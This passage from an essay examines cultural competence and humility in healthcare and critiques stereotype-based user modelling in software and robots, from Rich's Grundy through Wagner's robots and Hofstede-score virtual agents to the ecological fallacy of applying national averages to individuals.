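4. Ask about the stresses and supports in the patient's life, including work, money and family.
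5. Consider how the clinician's own culture, and that of medicine and the hospital, affects the relationship.
6. Ask whether attention to culture is helping in this case or doing harm, since patients may find it intrusive or feel singled out.

The fourth step would have revealed the bus driver's shifts. For busy clinicians, Kleinman and Benson reduce the interview to asking patients what matters most to them in their illness and treatment.

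Clinicians who use the interview still consider culture. Miss Lin, a 24-year-old Chinese student in the United States, improved over six weeks of treatment for a mixed depressive-anxiety disorder and then refused further care. An anthropologist learned that one of Miss Lin's cousins was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and that the stigma in the family was so strong that she could not accept a psychiatric diagnosis. Miss Lin pointed out that in China people would call her condition neurasthenia or stress. The clinicians got back in touch with her, using that label. Kleinman and Benson add that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression, so a rule to use the word "neurasthenia" with Chinese patients would have stereotyped them, as the trait list does.

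A robot could ask most of these questions, though the fifth step needs the same self-examination as cultural awareness. But asking them would not be enough. Kleinman, who devised the questions in the third step, had often seen clinicians treat the answers as measurements, like blood pressure, and use them to end a conversation. A robot would do the same if it stored the answer to "Is your ethnicity important to you?" as a yes or no in a database.

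### Cultural humility

Tervalon and Murray-García had already proposed replacing competence with *cultural humility*, a lifelong commitment to examining oneself, correcting the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and working with communities as partners. They objected to the idea that a doctor could master a fixed body of cultural knowledge and pass a test in it. They cited research in which doctors asked over 90 per cent of the questions in a consultation. A humble doctor would become "the student of the patient" and let the patient lead more often.

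One example from nursing is a man who is Mexican American, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. Only he can explain how these fit together and which of them matter to his illness.

They also argue that the doctors' problem is often not a lack of knowledge. In one emergency department, Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers, whatever their language or insurance. A follow-up study at the same institution found no difference in how much pain doctors thought the two groups were in. If the doctors recognised the pain equally well, a lecture on Latino culture would probably not have changed their prescriptions. Neither study tested whether self-examination would have changed them.

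One objection is that a carer with no background knowledge makes the patient do the teaching. The patient may be in pain or speak the carer's language poorly, and may have to repeat the lesson to the next nurse. Tervalon and Murray-García themselves give the example of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin. A doctor who has never heard of it may think a Cambodian child has been abused, and the parents would then have to explain the custom while under suspicion.

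But Tervalon and Murray-García use the example to insist that doctors should learn about such practices, so the reply is an objection to ignorance more than to humility as they describe it. Some educators have gone further than they did and reject cultural competence because it risks stereotyping. Corrigan and Kearney (2026), in *Becoming the student of the patient*, report a continuing divide between these educators and those who think carers need both humility and cultural knowledge. HealthCity's *Combatting Racism*, from Boston Medical Center, takes the second view, as does *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (2026), which makes humility part of competence training. The second view seems right, because the doctor needs to have heard of coining to ask the parents a sensible question about it.

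A robot can remember a user's answers, so the user has to teach it only once, whereas a hospital patient may meet a new nurse at every shift. But humility is difficult to turn into instructions for a robot. *When in Rome…* (2024) counts it as a strength that humility does not require carers to be experts on a patient's culture, but notes that several scholars think it lacks a concrete definition.

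### Whether training helps patients

In 2006 Kleinman and Benson wrote that no robust research showed that systematic attention to culture improved clinical services. There is more evidence now, though most of it concerns the carers. The systematic review *Healthcare Professionals’ Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care* (2025) concludes that training improves knowledge, attitudes, confidence and patient outcomes, but that the effects are often small and tend to fade.

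In one of the studies it covers, the share of dietitians with favourable attitudes rose from 83 to 92 per cent after training, and their competence in consultations rose from 60 to 80 per cent, but their skills had declined two months later. In another, attitudes improved immediately after the course and then fell below their starting level.

The review's figures for patients' health come from a programme in which pharmacists led the training. The measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Among Asian patients the mean fell from 6.9 to 6.7 per cent, and among those with poorly controlled diabetes it fell from 8.0 to 7.65 per cent. These improvements are modest, and the training may not have caused all of them, because patients picked out for high readings tend to have lower ones the next time even without any training.

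There is less evidence for cultural humility. Corrigan and Kearney acknowledge the criticism that it lacks evidence of any effect on patients. At their medical school in Belfast, 188 of 312 first-year students answered a survey and rated the importance of humility in clinical practice at 4.83 out of 5, which shows that they liked the idea. *Effectiveness of cultural humility and cultural competence training interventions for healthcare students* (2026), a meta-analysis about care for sexual and gender minorities, also evaluates training mainly by what the students learned. Papadopoulos and Lazzarino ran an online course to prepare care staff for working with robots. Of the 196 people who completed the final questionnaire, 66 per cent said their cultural knowledge and communication had improved, but nobody measured the effect on those they cared for.

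When engineers adopted cultural competence as a goal for robots, there was little proof that it benefits patients. The results for nurses and dietitians also don't carry over directly, because people forget their training within months, while a robot keeps its cultural information until somebody changes it, including any part that is wrong or out of date. Bruno and colleagues treated the value of cultural competence in a robot as an open question and planned to test it with care home residents in Britain and Japan.

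## Grundy and the robots that were given stereotypes on purpose

Some computer scientists were writing lists of group traits into their programs, and calling them stereotypes, while nurses were learning to distrust such lists. Elaine Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that recommended novels. The *Preface* to a later volume on user modelling names Grundy as one of two possible starting points for the field.

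Grundy was meant to do the job of a librarian. A librarian who is asked for books about China can see roughly how old the person is, assumes that they do not read Chinese until something suggests otherwise, and asks about the rest. Grundy could not see its users, and Rich did not want it to question them at length. Long questionnaires are tiresome, and she cited psychological research showing that people describe themselves unreliably. So the program had to guess a great deal from a few facts, and it used stereotypes to do so. In *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich stressed that she meant the word "stereotype" in a purely descriptive sense.

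### How Grundy stored a stereotype

A stereotype in Grundy was a list of traits, each with a value and a confidence rating. Most values ran from −5 to 5. The ratings ran from 0 to 1,000 and expressed how likely someone who fitted the stereotype was to have the trait. The stereotype SPORTS-PERSON, for example, gave a liking for thrills the value 5 with a rating of 700, and a liking for romance the value −5 with a rating of 500. The program therefore assumed that sporty people like thrills and, with less confidence, that they strongly dislike romance.

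A *trigger* activated the stereotype. It could be a word the user typed, a first name, or another stereotype, as when SCIENTIST activated EDUCATED-PERSON. Each trigger had its own rating. A user who did not watch television activated NON-TV-PERSON, which described someone educated and serious, but only with a rating of 800, because the user might be unable to afford one.

Grundy used two separate ratings, so it could account both for a user who had been put in the wrong category and for one who was in the right category but not typical of it. A care robot that stores only "Hindu: vegetarian" can't account for either kind of user.

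Rich arranged the stereotypes in a hierarchy. ANY-PERSON, at the top, gave middling values with very low ratings for every trait, partly so that the program would not offend anyone before it knew more about them. RELIGIOUS-PERSON was further down, with CHRISTIAN and JEW below it, and CATHOLIC and PROTESTANT below CHRISTIAN. A specific stereotype inherited each trait from the general ones above it unless it had its own entry for that trait. Rich expected Jewish users to be less pious than other religious people, so the piety entry under JEW replaced the one under RELIGIOUS-PERSON.

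Grundy combined all the active stereotypes into a model of the individual user. For each trait, it stored a value, a confidence rating and the reasons for the value. When stereotypes gave different values on a numerical scale, Grundy averaged them, weighted by their ratings, and lowered its confidence in the result. One woman told Grundy she was a feminist and an intellectual. The FEMINIST stereotype put her piety at −5 with a rating of 800. After the WOMAN and INTELLECTUAL stereotypes had contributed, her model showed −3 with a rating of 423.

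### One reader's conversation with Grundy

Rich printed a conversation between Grundy and a user called John Greene. Grundy activated the ANY-PERSON stereotype because he was new to the system, and MAN because of his first name. From MAN it inferred that he liked suspense and fast plots, could tolerate a lot of violence, and had no interest in romance. It then asked him to describe himself in a few words. He typed seven, three of which it did not recognize, so it asked him to try again. His second list included "jewish", "playful" and "eccentric".

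Grundy looked for books that matched a trait on which John seemed to differ clearly from the average. It chose his liberal politics, which it had inferred from the word "jewish", and suggested *Earth Angels* by Susan Cahill, a novel about a Catholic girl who becomes a nun and leaves shortly before her final vows. John had not read it and did not like the sound of it.

Grundy had recorded its reasons for the choice, so it could go through them to find the mistake. It asked whether the problem was the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the book's politics, and John said no each time. Then it asked whether he was interested in the relationship of man to God. He was not, so Grundy changed that entry in its model of him.

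Grundy based its next suggestion, *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, on "eccentric". John had already read the book and liked it, so Grundy used everything it had stored about the book to refine its model of him. It then suggested Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he thought sounded good.

Rich defended the mistake about God as reasonable, since people who mention a religious group are often interested in religious ideas, though she noted that "Jewish" may also refer to an ethnic group. The mistake wasted only a minute or so of John's time, and four questions were enough to find the false assumption because the program had recorded where each assumption came from.

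### How a correction changed the model and the stereotype

Rich explained in 1983 that a user's direct answers could outrank inferences from behaviour, which could outrank stereotypes. Grundy also kept separate stores for the current conversation, the individual user and the world in general, and searched them in that order. A fact about John could therefore override a generalisation without erasing it for everyone else. The program saved his model in a file for his next visit. A care robot built this way would stop offering Mr Sen the vegetarian menu once he asked for fish, and would still have the record the next day.

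Each correction also changed the stereotype slightly. Rich gave this formula for a trait's new value:

new value = (c × old value + value suggested by the new evidence) / (c + 1)

The constant c determines how slowly the stereotype changes. Suppose c is 9 and the MAN stereotype has a value of 4 for liking suspense. If a male user's value turns out to be −1, the stereotype's new value is (9 × 4 − 1) / 10, or 3.5.

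Grundy divided the rating of the new evidence by the old confidence rating, then added the result to the old rating if the evidence agreed with the stereotype and subtracted it if the two conflicted. After a conflict, the program could not tell whether the stereotype was wrong, the trigger was wrong or the user was an exception, so it reduced its confidence in both the stereotype and the trigger. But the reductions were small. Completely certain evidence against a trait rated 500 would lower the rating to 498, and it would take more than ninety such contradictions to lower it to 250.

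Rich wanted the stereotype to change slowly so that a few unusual users could not distort it for everybody. That is sensible if the stereotype starts out roughly right, but if it is badly wrong, users who correct it help themselves while the next person still meets almost the same assumption.

Grundy might never have discovered some of its mistakes, because it looked for them by asking users why they had rejected a suggestion, and so did not ask about books it had never suggested. Before making a suggestion, it discarded books that exceeded certain limits, such as the user's supposed tolerance for violence. The model of the feminist intellectual put that tolerance at −5, the lowest possible value, and the only recorded reason was WOMAN. If she actually enjoyed violent thrillers, Grundy would probably never have offered her one.

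### What the test of Grundy measured

Twenty-three people used Grundy, which by the end had 90 stereotypes and 115 triggers. After each conversation, Rich had the program suggest some random books so that she could compare them with the ones it had chosen using the user model. Users said that 102 of the 141 suggestions based on the model sounded good (72 per cent), compared with 54 of the 114 random ones (47 per cent).

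The large difference shows that a rough model of the user was better than none, but not how much the stereotypes contributed. Grundy used the model to choose both the books and which of their features to mention, while in the random condition it picked both at random. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better descriptions rather than better books. The models also included corrections that users had made during the conversation. Rich did not compare Grundy with a program that recommended generally popular novels to everyone, which might also have beaten random choice.

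Rich also reported that Grundy inferred that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted this interest (SCIENTIST, ARTIST and CONTEMPLATIVE) but said he was definitely not interested. The three stereotypes may all rest on the same idea about educated people, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

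Rich wrote in 1983 that the stereotypes were "merely my intuitions about people and the books they read". The most heavily used, MAN, initially assumed a strong preference for fast and suspenseful novels. Grundy's male users were all university staff and graduate students, many of whom liked philosophical books, and the program gradually lowered its values for pace and suspense. Rich took this as a sign that a system could start from poor data and adapt to each community. However, Grundy had learned the taste of male academics and still applied it under the label MAN.

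### Correctable defaults after Grundy

Stereotypes soon became a standard technique. In *User Modeling*, a survey of the field, Kobsa (1993) writes that the developer's job is to find subgroups of users, choose a few signs by which a computer can recognise their members, and write down what members are likely to have in common. Most of the stereotypes he lists concern expertise, such as whether someone is a beginner with an operating system.

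A later program called GUMS dropped a stereotype if a new fact contradicted one of its definite claims, and replaced it with the nearest more general stereotype that did not include the claim. Suppose such a program classed a user as CATHOLIC, a stereotype that included going to Mass, and was then told that she never went. It would fall back on CHRISTIAN and lose its other assumptions about Catholics, some of which might be true of her. Grundy would have changed the one assumption and kept the rest, although a stereotype that has failed once is more likely to fail again. GUMS's approach seems better when the mistake suggests that the user is in the wrong group, and Grundy's seems better when she is an unusual member of the right group.

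Kobsa noted that stereotypes were especially prone to error, and that developers were therefore paying more attention to letting users inspect and change their own models. In a system called UM, the model belonged to the user, who could even sabotage it. Kobsa doubted that this would work for larger models, which would contain many trivial assumptions in a formal language that users could not easily read.

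A program can fail to give up a stereotype even if it has no emotional attachment to it. Rich had expected this lack of attachment to give computers an advantage over people. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested three small language models on simulated conversations. In some of them, a user stated their gender, race, age or social class, then spent six rounds discussing food, hobbies or other things stereotypically associated with a different group. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the model's assumption about the user from its internal activity. For a number of groups, the stereotype outweighed what the user had said, and all three models made assumptions about gender that contradicted the user's statement.

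The models mostly retained the introduction when the later conversation was neutral, so they had not simply forgotten it. Rich had written a rule that made Grundy give priority to direct statements, and these models had no such rule. Neplenbroek and colleagues restored the stated identity by adjusting the models' internal activity, so the fault can be corrected if someone looks for it.

### A robot that formed its own stereotypes

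Alan Wagner, a roboticist at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, wanted robots to help in emergencies. In an interview for Inverse's *Georgia Tech's Stereotyping Robot Is the Future of AI, Not Racism*, he described a robot that knocks on a door to lead somebody out of a building. The person who answers may be four years old or 95, and the robot has no time to get to know them. Other roboticists had already used user categories that programmers defined in advance. The robot in *Robots that Stereotype* (Wagner, 2016) had to work out the categories from the people it met.

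For each person, the robot stored a list of visible or reported features, a list of the actions the person took, and the results of those actions. It formed and used stereotypes as follows.

1. It added the new person's model to its collection, which at the start contained only a model of the robot itself.
2. It treated every model as a separate cluster, then merged clusters whose members behaved alike. The measure was the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the items in two models that the models do not have in common. If two people performed six different actions between them and shared four, the distance for actions would be one third.
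3. It averaged each cluster into a typical partner, which was the stereotype. An action went into the stereotype if at least half the members performed it.
4. It trained a decision tree, a series of questions about features, to predict from a person's appearance which stereotype they belonged to.
5. When it met somebody new, it ran their features through the tree and used the resulting stereotype to predict what they would do. It then adjusted its model of that person as it watched them.

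The clusters depend only on conduct. The robot considers appearance at the fourth step, when it looks for whatever visible feature happens to separate them.

In the test, a small humanoid robot called Nao and a human partner played a game about choosing tools. Each had three tools, and they scored only if they chose tools from the same set, such as an axe and a fire extinguisher, so the robot had to predict whether its partner would choose like a firefighter, a paramedic or a police officer. One person played all the partners, wearing Halloween costumes with wigs and false beards. Uniform colour and the presence of a badge indicated the partner's job, but other features, including beard, age, skin colour and gender, were assigned at random.

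In an earlier simulation with 20 partners of four types, a robot that used stereotypes needed an average of 4.45 interactions to reach 80 per cent accuracy about a new partner, compared with 10.2 for a robot that started afresh with each person. Wagner also tested the real Nao using only uniform colour, the feature it had found most informative. Its success rose from 45 per cent after it had met one person of each type to 100 per cent after five. Guessing would have given 33 per cent.

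These numbers show that stereotypes save time when people do fall into types. Wagner acknowledges that his task did not allow for individual responses, and everyone in a firefighter's uniform wanted firefighting tools, apart from the exceptions he deliberately included. Uniforms are also unusually good evidence, because employers issue them to show what somebody does, and there is no comparable evidence of how an Italian likes to be greeted.

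### Who meets the mistake first

Wagner did include exceptions in some experiments. In one, the Nao played four games with each of 15 partners dressed as firefighters. The sixth, eleventh and fourteenth partners chose tools that firefighters would not use. The robot scored a point for each match and lost one for each mismatch. With the first exception it was wrong all four times and scored −4, and with the other two it scored −3 and −2. With the typical partners it did as well as in a run without exceptions. Wagner describes the effect of the exceptions as local. This limits the harm to the robot's average score, but it also means that the atypical people received nearly all the bad service, which a designer who looked only at the average could miss.

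The order of meetings also matters. In *The Impact of Stereotyping Errors on a Robot's Social Development*, Wagner (2012) simulated a robot playing 15 games with each of 15 partners, two of whom were atypical. When the atypical partners came twelfth and thirteenth, the robot recovered quickly, from 3.8 correct choices with the second of them to 11.43 with the next partner. When they came second and third, it made only 5.10 correct choices with the fourth partner and had still reached only 9.53 by the fifteenth. Overall, it was right 83 per cent of the time when the atypical partners came late and 56 per cent when they came early. The number of atypical partners was the same, so the robot made most of the additional mistakes with typical ones.

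Wagner concludes that designers should make sure the first people a robot interacts with are typical of their group, and compares this to parenting. The advice would help with firefighters, whose job defines what is typical. For cultures, somebody would have to decide who counts as a typical Hindu or Italian before the robot met any, and the robot would then learn the stereotype held by whoever chose the examples.

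In one set of experiments, every firefighter the robot had met had a beard, so it learned to treat a beard as the best sign of a firefighter. Wagner reports that meeting a wider variety of people removes such errors. But the robot's list of features also included skin colour and gender, and it could just as easily have learned to rely on those if all the firefighters had been light-skinned men. In a profession that is mostly male, meeting more people would not remove the association, and the robot would still treat a woman firefighter as an exception.

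Anyone could read Grundy's entry for WOMAN and object to it before anyone used the program, but Wagner's robot learned its rule about beards, so nobody could object to that rule until he noticed it. He deliberately let the robot select which features mattered, so that the selection would be based on its experience rather than the programmer's opinions. This removes one source of prejudice, but it also means that no programmer writes the list of features and asks whether skin colour should be on it.

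A robot can also have hand-written stereotypes that depend on appearance. In *Cloud-based user modeling for social robots*, Botta, Camilleri and colleagues (2020) programmed a robot receptionist for a university department in Turin. The robot estimates visitors' ages from their faces, and is informal and playful with young people but formal and serious with older people. These were demonstration rules, and the team planned to add stereotypes based on sex, age and profession. The robot responds to emotion, telling a joke if a visitor looks sad, but the design has no way to give a cheerful 70-year-old the playful version.

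Wagner's robot and Grundy were better in this respect, since both treated a default as a first guess and revised it as evidence arrived. Both designs leave open how much harm a first guess may do before it is revised. For Grundy this hardly mattered, because an unwanted suggestion took up only a moment of the user's time. Wagner points out that in a rescue, a robot that fails to recognise a paramedic might get in the way of treatment. He considers it clearly wrong for a robot to use race in deciding whom to rescue, but leaves open whether it may use age or gender.

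Wagner argues that a robot that deals with many people must use categories, because the only alternative he can think of is learning a new model for each person. But his robot could already ask its partners questions. It asked about their age, height, skin colour and gender, and used the answers to guess their jobs. It never asked what their jobs were, which makes sense in an experiment on inference but not in ordinary use.

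## Virtual agents and greeting robots built on national averages

Wagner's robot had to work out its categories from the people it met, but other engineers took categories from social science. They usually grouped people by country, and often described each country with scores published by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The note beside Mrs Yamada's words refers to one of his scales when it describes Japan as extremely "uncertainty avoiding".

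### Where the scores came from

In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede explains that he began with more than 100,000 questionnaires about values from IBM employees in 40 countries. He had trained as a psychologist and first looked for patterns among individuals. After a long struggle, he found that the data made more sense when he compared the average answers of whole countries. At that level some questions went together, so that a country with a high average on one also tended to have a high average on the others. He combined such questions into four dimensions, and later studies added two. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website, explains them roughly as follows:

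- *Power distance* is how far less powerful people accept and expect that power is unequal.
- *Individualism* is how far people feel independent rather than part of a larger group. Its opposite is collectivism.
- *Masculinity* is how far a society expects men to be tough and admires winning. Its opposite is femininity.
- *Uncertainty avoidance* is anxiety about the unknown and a wish for fixed habits.
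- *Long-term orientation* is the belief that the world keeps changing and that people must prepare for the future.
- *Indulgence* is the view that it is good to follow one's impulses and enjoy life.

Each country's score runs from about 0 to 100. Hofstede explains in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) that he used employees from the same seven occupational categories in every IBM subsidiary, so that differences between jobs or employers would not be mistaken for differences between countries. This method is good for comparing countries but poor for finding out how people within a country differ, because it deliberately leaves out most kinds of people.

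Some of the scores also rest on very little data. Those for the Arabic-speaking countries come from 79 IBM employees in the late 1960s and 62 in the early 1970s, across seven countries. Hofstede left these countries out of his 1980 book because the samples were too small, and later combined them into one region. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, the original American score for individualism may have been too high because the IBM sample was mostly white. In *Hofstede's globe* (2021), Geert's son, Gert Jan Hofstede, maps a score for every country, but he filled the gaps with his own "best guesses".

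*Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?* (Mansouri and Taylor, 2023) suggests that the scores attract roboticists because they seem to offer a simple way to quantify culture, though critics accuse the scores of promoting stereotypes. An engineer can add a country by looking up another row in a table. The scores also appear to predict behaviour. Hofstede lists more than 400 correlations between them and other national statistics. For example, people walk faster in individualist countries and drive faster in countries that avoid uncertainty.

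### A program that decided its user was Swedish

Rehm, Bee and colleagues (2007), in *Too close for comfort?*, used the scores to control animated figures in a virtual beer garden. The figures stood in groups and talked while the user watched, holding a Nintendo Wii games console remote. The program estimated the user's culture from how they moved the remote, then adapted the figures' behaviour to that culture.

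It did this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which learning one fact changes the estimates of others. The top layer was the user's culture, which could be Arab, Chinese, German, Israeli, Japanese, Swedish, Thai or American. The middle layer held five of Hofstede's dimensions, with each country's scores simplified to low, medium or high. The bottom layer covered how far apart people stand, how loudly they speak, and how often, widely, quickly and forcefully they gesture.

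The researchers had no measurements linking the dimensions to the behaviour, so they relied on "synthetic cultures", imaginary societies that Hofstede and two co-authors had described in a book of exercises. Each society is at one extreme of a single dimension. In the extremely individualist one, for instance, people speak loudly and stand far apart. Much then depends on the designers' judgement, as Sweden's scores illustrate.

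| Dimension | Sweden's score | Distance in the matching imaginary society |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 31 | Close |
| Individualism | 71 | Far |
| Masculinity | 5 | Close |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 29 | Close |
| Long-term orientation | 33 | Close |

Swedes would stand close together based on four of the five scores, yet the program's Swedish figures stood far apart. Presumably the designers gave individualism more influence on distance than the other dimensions. Rehm and colleagues acknowledge that the exact probabilities are hard to define.

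A Bayesian network can infer behaviour from culture or culture from behaviour. In the researchers' main example, a user made one slow, gentle gesture that took up little space, and the program calculated a 92 per cent probability that the user was Swedish. That probability rose to 98 per cent if the user also stood far from the figures. If the user stood very close, it fell to 56 per cent, and the probability that the user was Thai rose to 34 per cent.

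These percentages can't be the real chances that such a user is Swedish, because the team worked in Augsburg, Germany, where someone who gestures slowly is far more likely to be a quiet German than a Swede. At best, the program found which of eight national descriptions best fitted the gesture. It would also have to match a Norwegian, or an American with a sore shoulder, to one of those eight.

After estimating the user's culture, the program selected the most probable one, treated it as certain and ran the network in reverse. For Sweden, the figures stood far apart, spoke at medium volume and made a few small, slow gestures. They behaved the same way whether the user's estimated probability of being Swedish was 56 or 98 per cent. The user at 56 per cent had stood very close, which counted as evidence against Sweden, but once the program had selected Sweden, it used the Swedish average to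 set the distance between the figures and ignored how close that user had stood.

Rehm and colleagues suggest that a later version could take all the probabilities into account. They also say that individual quirks will cause no problem as long as users do not depart too far from their culture's typical behaviour, but designers should worry about the users who do. The paper's only test involved three people and measured whether the software could tell large gestures from small ones, fast from slow and forceful from gentle. The software recognised between 94 and 100 per cent of most types but only 72 per cent of small gestures. The test did not measure whether the software identified anyone's culture correctly.

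### Adding recordings of real meetings

Because answers to a questionnaire might not match how people behave, the team filmed 21 Germans and 26 Japanese people in conversation with actors, including a first meeting with an actor who posed as a fellow student. Lugrin, Frommel and André, in *Modeling and Evaluating a Bayesian Network of Culture-dependent Behaviors* (2015), used the first meetings to build a better network. They divided the conversations into 2,155 segments of about a clause each and recorded the topic, the type of remark, and any accompanying gesture or arm posture for each segment. The network learned from these records how often each behaviour occurred in each country.

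Hofstede's dimensions had a smaller role in this version. Lugrin and colleagues found no clear statements in the literature about how postures such as folded arms relate to the dimensions, so they linked postures and gesture types directly to the country. Only the energy and size of gestures still depended on the dimensions. Even for these, recordings from two countries cannot show which of five dimensions explains a difference between them. Italy's scores would therefore give an engineer no sound basis for predicting how Italians gesture.

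The new network also allowed for variety. Rehm's figures always did whatever was most probable, so all the figures from one culture behaved alike. Lugrin's figures chose behaviours at random according to their probabilities, so if Germans folded their arms in 40 per cent of segments, a German figure would do so about 40 per cent of the time. This represents a group more fairly, but it does not make a figure better suited to a particular user.

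When Lugrin and colleagues tested the network on segments it had not learned from, it predicted the type of gesture correctly 88 per cent of the time. But people had gestured in only 11 per cent of the segments, so a program that always predicted no gesture would have done just as well. In the segments that did contain a gesture, the network was right 34 per cent of the time, which the researchers considered no better than chance. It did better with arm postures, at 61 per cent. When they swapped the countries, so that the network treated Germans as Japanese and vice versa, its accuracy on postures fell below 2 per cent.

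The Germans and Japanese people in the films clearly held their arms differently. However, the researchers set aside segments for the test, not whole people, so the network had usually been trained on other segments of the same person's conversation. Somebody who kept their arms folded for five minutes would have supplied many segments, some for training and some for the test. With only about twenty people from each country, a few personal habits could easily look like national ones. The test therefore does not show how well the network would predict the posture of a German who was not in the training data.

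It also did not measure whether users liked the result. In earlier studies with scripted figures, people tended to prefer some of the behaviours typical of their own culture. In *Modeling culture in intelligent virtual agents* (Mascarenhas, Degens and colleagues, 2015), Portuguese participants rated collectivist agents more highly than Dutch participants did, as Hofstede's scores would suggest, but the two groups liked individualist agents about equally.

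### A robot that learned to greet Germans

Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, started from published studies of how people greet one another rather than from Hofstede's dimensions. They wanted a robot to learn like a traveller who offers a handshake in Japan, receives a bow and soon adjusts. They gave ARMAR-IIIb, a human-sized robot in Karlsruhe, Japanese greeting customs and had it greet Germans.

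The robot could bow, nod, shake hands, raise a hand or hug, although its bow was limited because it could not bend forward. Its choice depended on the user's gender, the location, whether the user was of higher or lower status, and how well they knew each other. A separate part of the program chose the words, taking the time of day into account as well. For situations it had no entry for, the robot used a *naive Bayes classifier*, which estimates the probability of each greeting like this:

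p(greeting | situation) ∝ p(greeting) × p(feature 1 | greeting) × p(feature 2 | greeting) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies how common a greeting is by how often each feature of the situation accompanies it. Suppose 60 per cent of greetings are bows and 40 per cent are raised hands, and 70 per cent of bows and 10 per cent of raised hands are directed at someone of higher status. For a user of higher status, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the bow and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the raised hand, so the probability of a bow is 0.42 / 0.46, or 91 per cent. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, for any given greeting, the features are unrelated. Trovato and colleagues chose it because it needs little data and they could adapt it to gaps in the published studies, many of which covered only gender or only status.

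After each greeting, the participant rated how appropriate it was for the situation on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who gave a 3 or less also said which greeting would have been appropriate, and which situation, if any, would have suited the robot's greeting. The program raised or lowered the weights based on these answers, making smaller changes over time, and stopped learning once it had tried every feature and the weights had settled.

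The robot adapted over 30 greetings with 18 Germans, some of whom took part more than once. By the end, it bowed much less and shook hands more. It had also begun to choose hugs, which were absent from the Japanese data, because some participants said a hug would be appropriate. It had stopped using a literal German translation of a Japanese workplace greeting that thanks people for their effort.

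To measure the change, Trovato and colleagues added up the squared differences between the robot's final weights and each of two sets of weights from published studies. The total was 0.636 for the Japanese set and 0.324 for the German set, a statistically significant difference. The robot had therefore moved closer to German customs as described in published research, even though the team had deliberately given it a wrong starting point.

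But the robot learned one set of rules for all Germans. If a woman said she would rather have a hug, her answer affected how the robot greeted the next woman in a similar situation. When the first woman came back, the robot treated her as an acquaintance rather than a stranger, but it had no record of her preference. More than thirty years earlier, Grundy had saved a model of each reader for the next visit.

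The questionnaire also asked about norms rather than personal wishes, so somebody who hates shaking hands could truthfully answer that a handshake was appropriate. Because the program made smaller and smaller changes as it learned, early participants influenced it more than later ones, and a person who arrived after it had stopped learning could not correct it.

### Why a country's average may mislead about a person

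The most basic objection to using Hofstede's scores for individuals is the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of inferring a fact about an individual from a group's average. McSweeney (2013), a critic of Hofstede, recounts a 1950 study by the sociologist William Robinson of illiteracy and foreign birth in the United States. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, however, immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of +0.12. Both figures were correct, and they differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Someone who relied on the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely than other people to be able to read.

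In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede himself calls it "a common error" to apply his dimensions to individuals. Answers that correlate across countries usually do not correlate across individuals, he explains, and may even correlate in the opposite direction, because people in a society often complement one another. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014) makes the same point about Hofstede's scales and those of GLOBE, a later international project. The average height of Swedes summarizes a trait that each of them has, but the answers behind Sweden's individualism score of 71 may not add up to any single trait in one person, in which case a robot cannot use the score to estimate one.

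*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) accuses Hofstede of making a similar mistake, by inferring from the United States' "masculine" score that its industrial relations are aggressive. The same objection applies to Rehm's network. Even if people in individualist countries stand further apart on average, the more individualist people within a country may not.

A second objection is that people in the same country differ a great deal. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's original four dimensions or similar ones. Only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. This matches the common summary that about 80 per cent of the variation is within countries. But Taras and colleagues compared the averages of groups of respondents, such as the students or managers in one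 study, and these averages hide differences among the people in each group. Among individuals, the share between countries should be even smaller.

Other figures support this. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of Hofstede's data by Gerhart and Fang, who found that country explained between 1 and 7 per cent of the variation in individual answers. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2 per cent. These figures probably understate the influence of country, because one answer to one question is a crude measure of a person's values. The true share for individuals may be between 4 and 20 per cent.

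An invented example shows what 20 per cent would mean for a robot. Two equally large groups of people differ in how far away they like a robot to stop, with an average of 100 centimetres in one group and 120 in the other. Within each group, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20 centimetres. Each group's average is 10 centimetres from the overall average of 110, so the variance between the groups is 10², or 100. The variance within them is 20², or 400. Differences between the groups therefore account for 100 of the total variance of 500, or 20 per cent, and the two averages are one within-group standard deviation apart.

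Now suppose the robot assumes that everyone in the first group prefers less than 110 centimetres and everyone in the second group prefers more. The midpoint is half a standard deviation from each average. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, 31 per cent of people lie beyond that point, so the robot is wrong about 31 per cent of them. Guessing at random would be wrong about 50 per cent. The error depends on how much of the variation lies between the groups:

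| Share of variance between the groups | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | People on the wrong side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 20% | 1 | 31% |
| 50% | 2 | 16% |

These figures assume two groups of equal size, each normally distributed with the same spread. Real groups will depart from these assumptions, and the 20 per cent figure comes from research on values, not on distance. As with habits, the errors add up when a robot relies on several scores.

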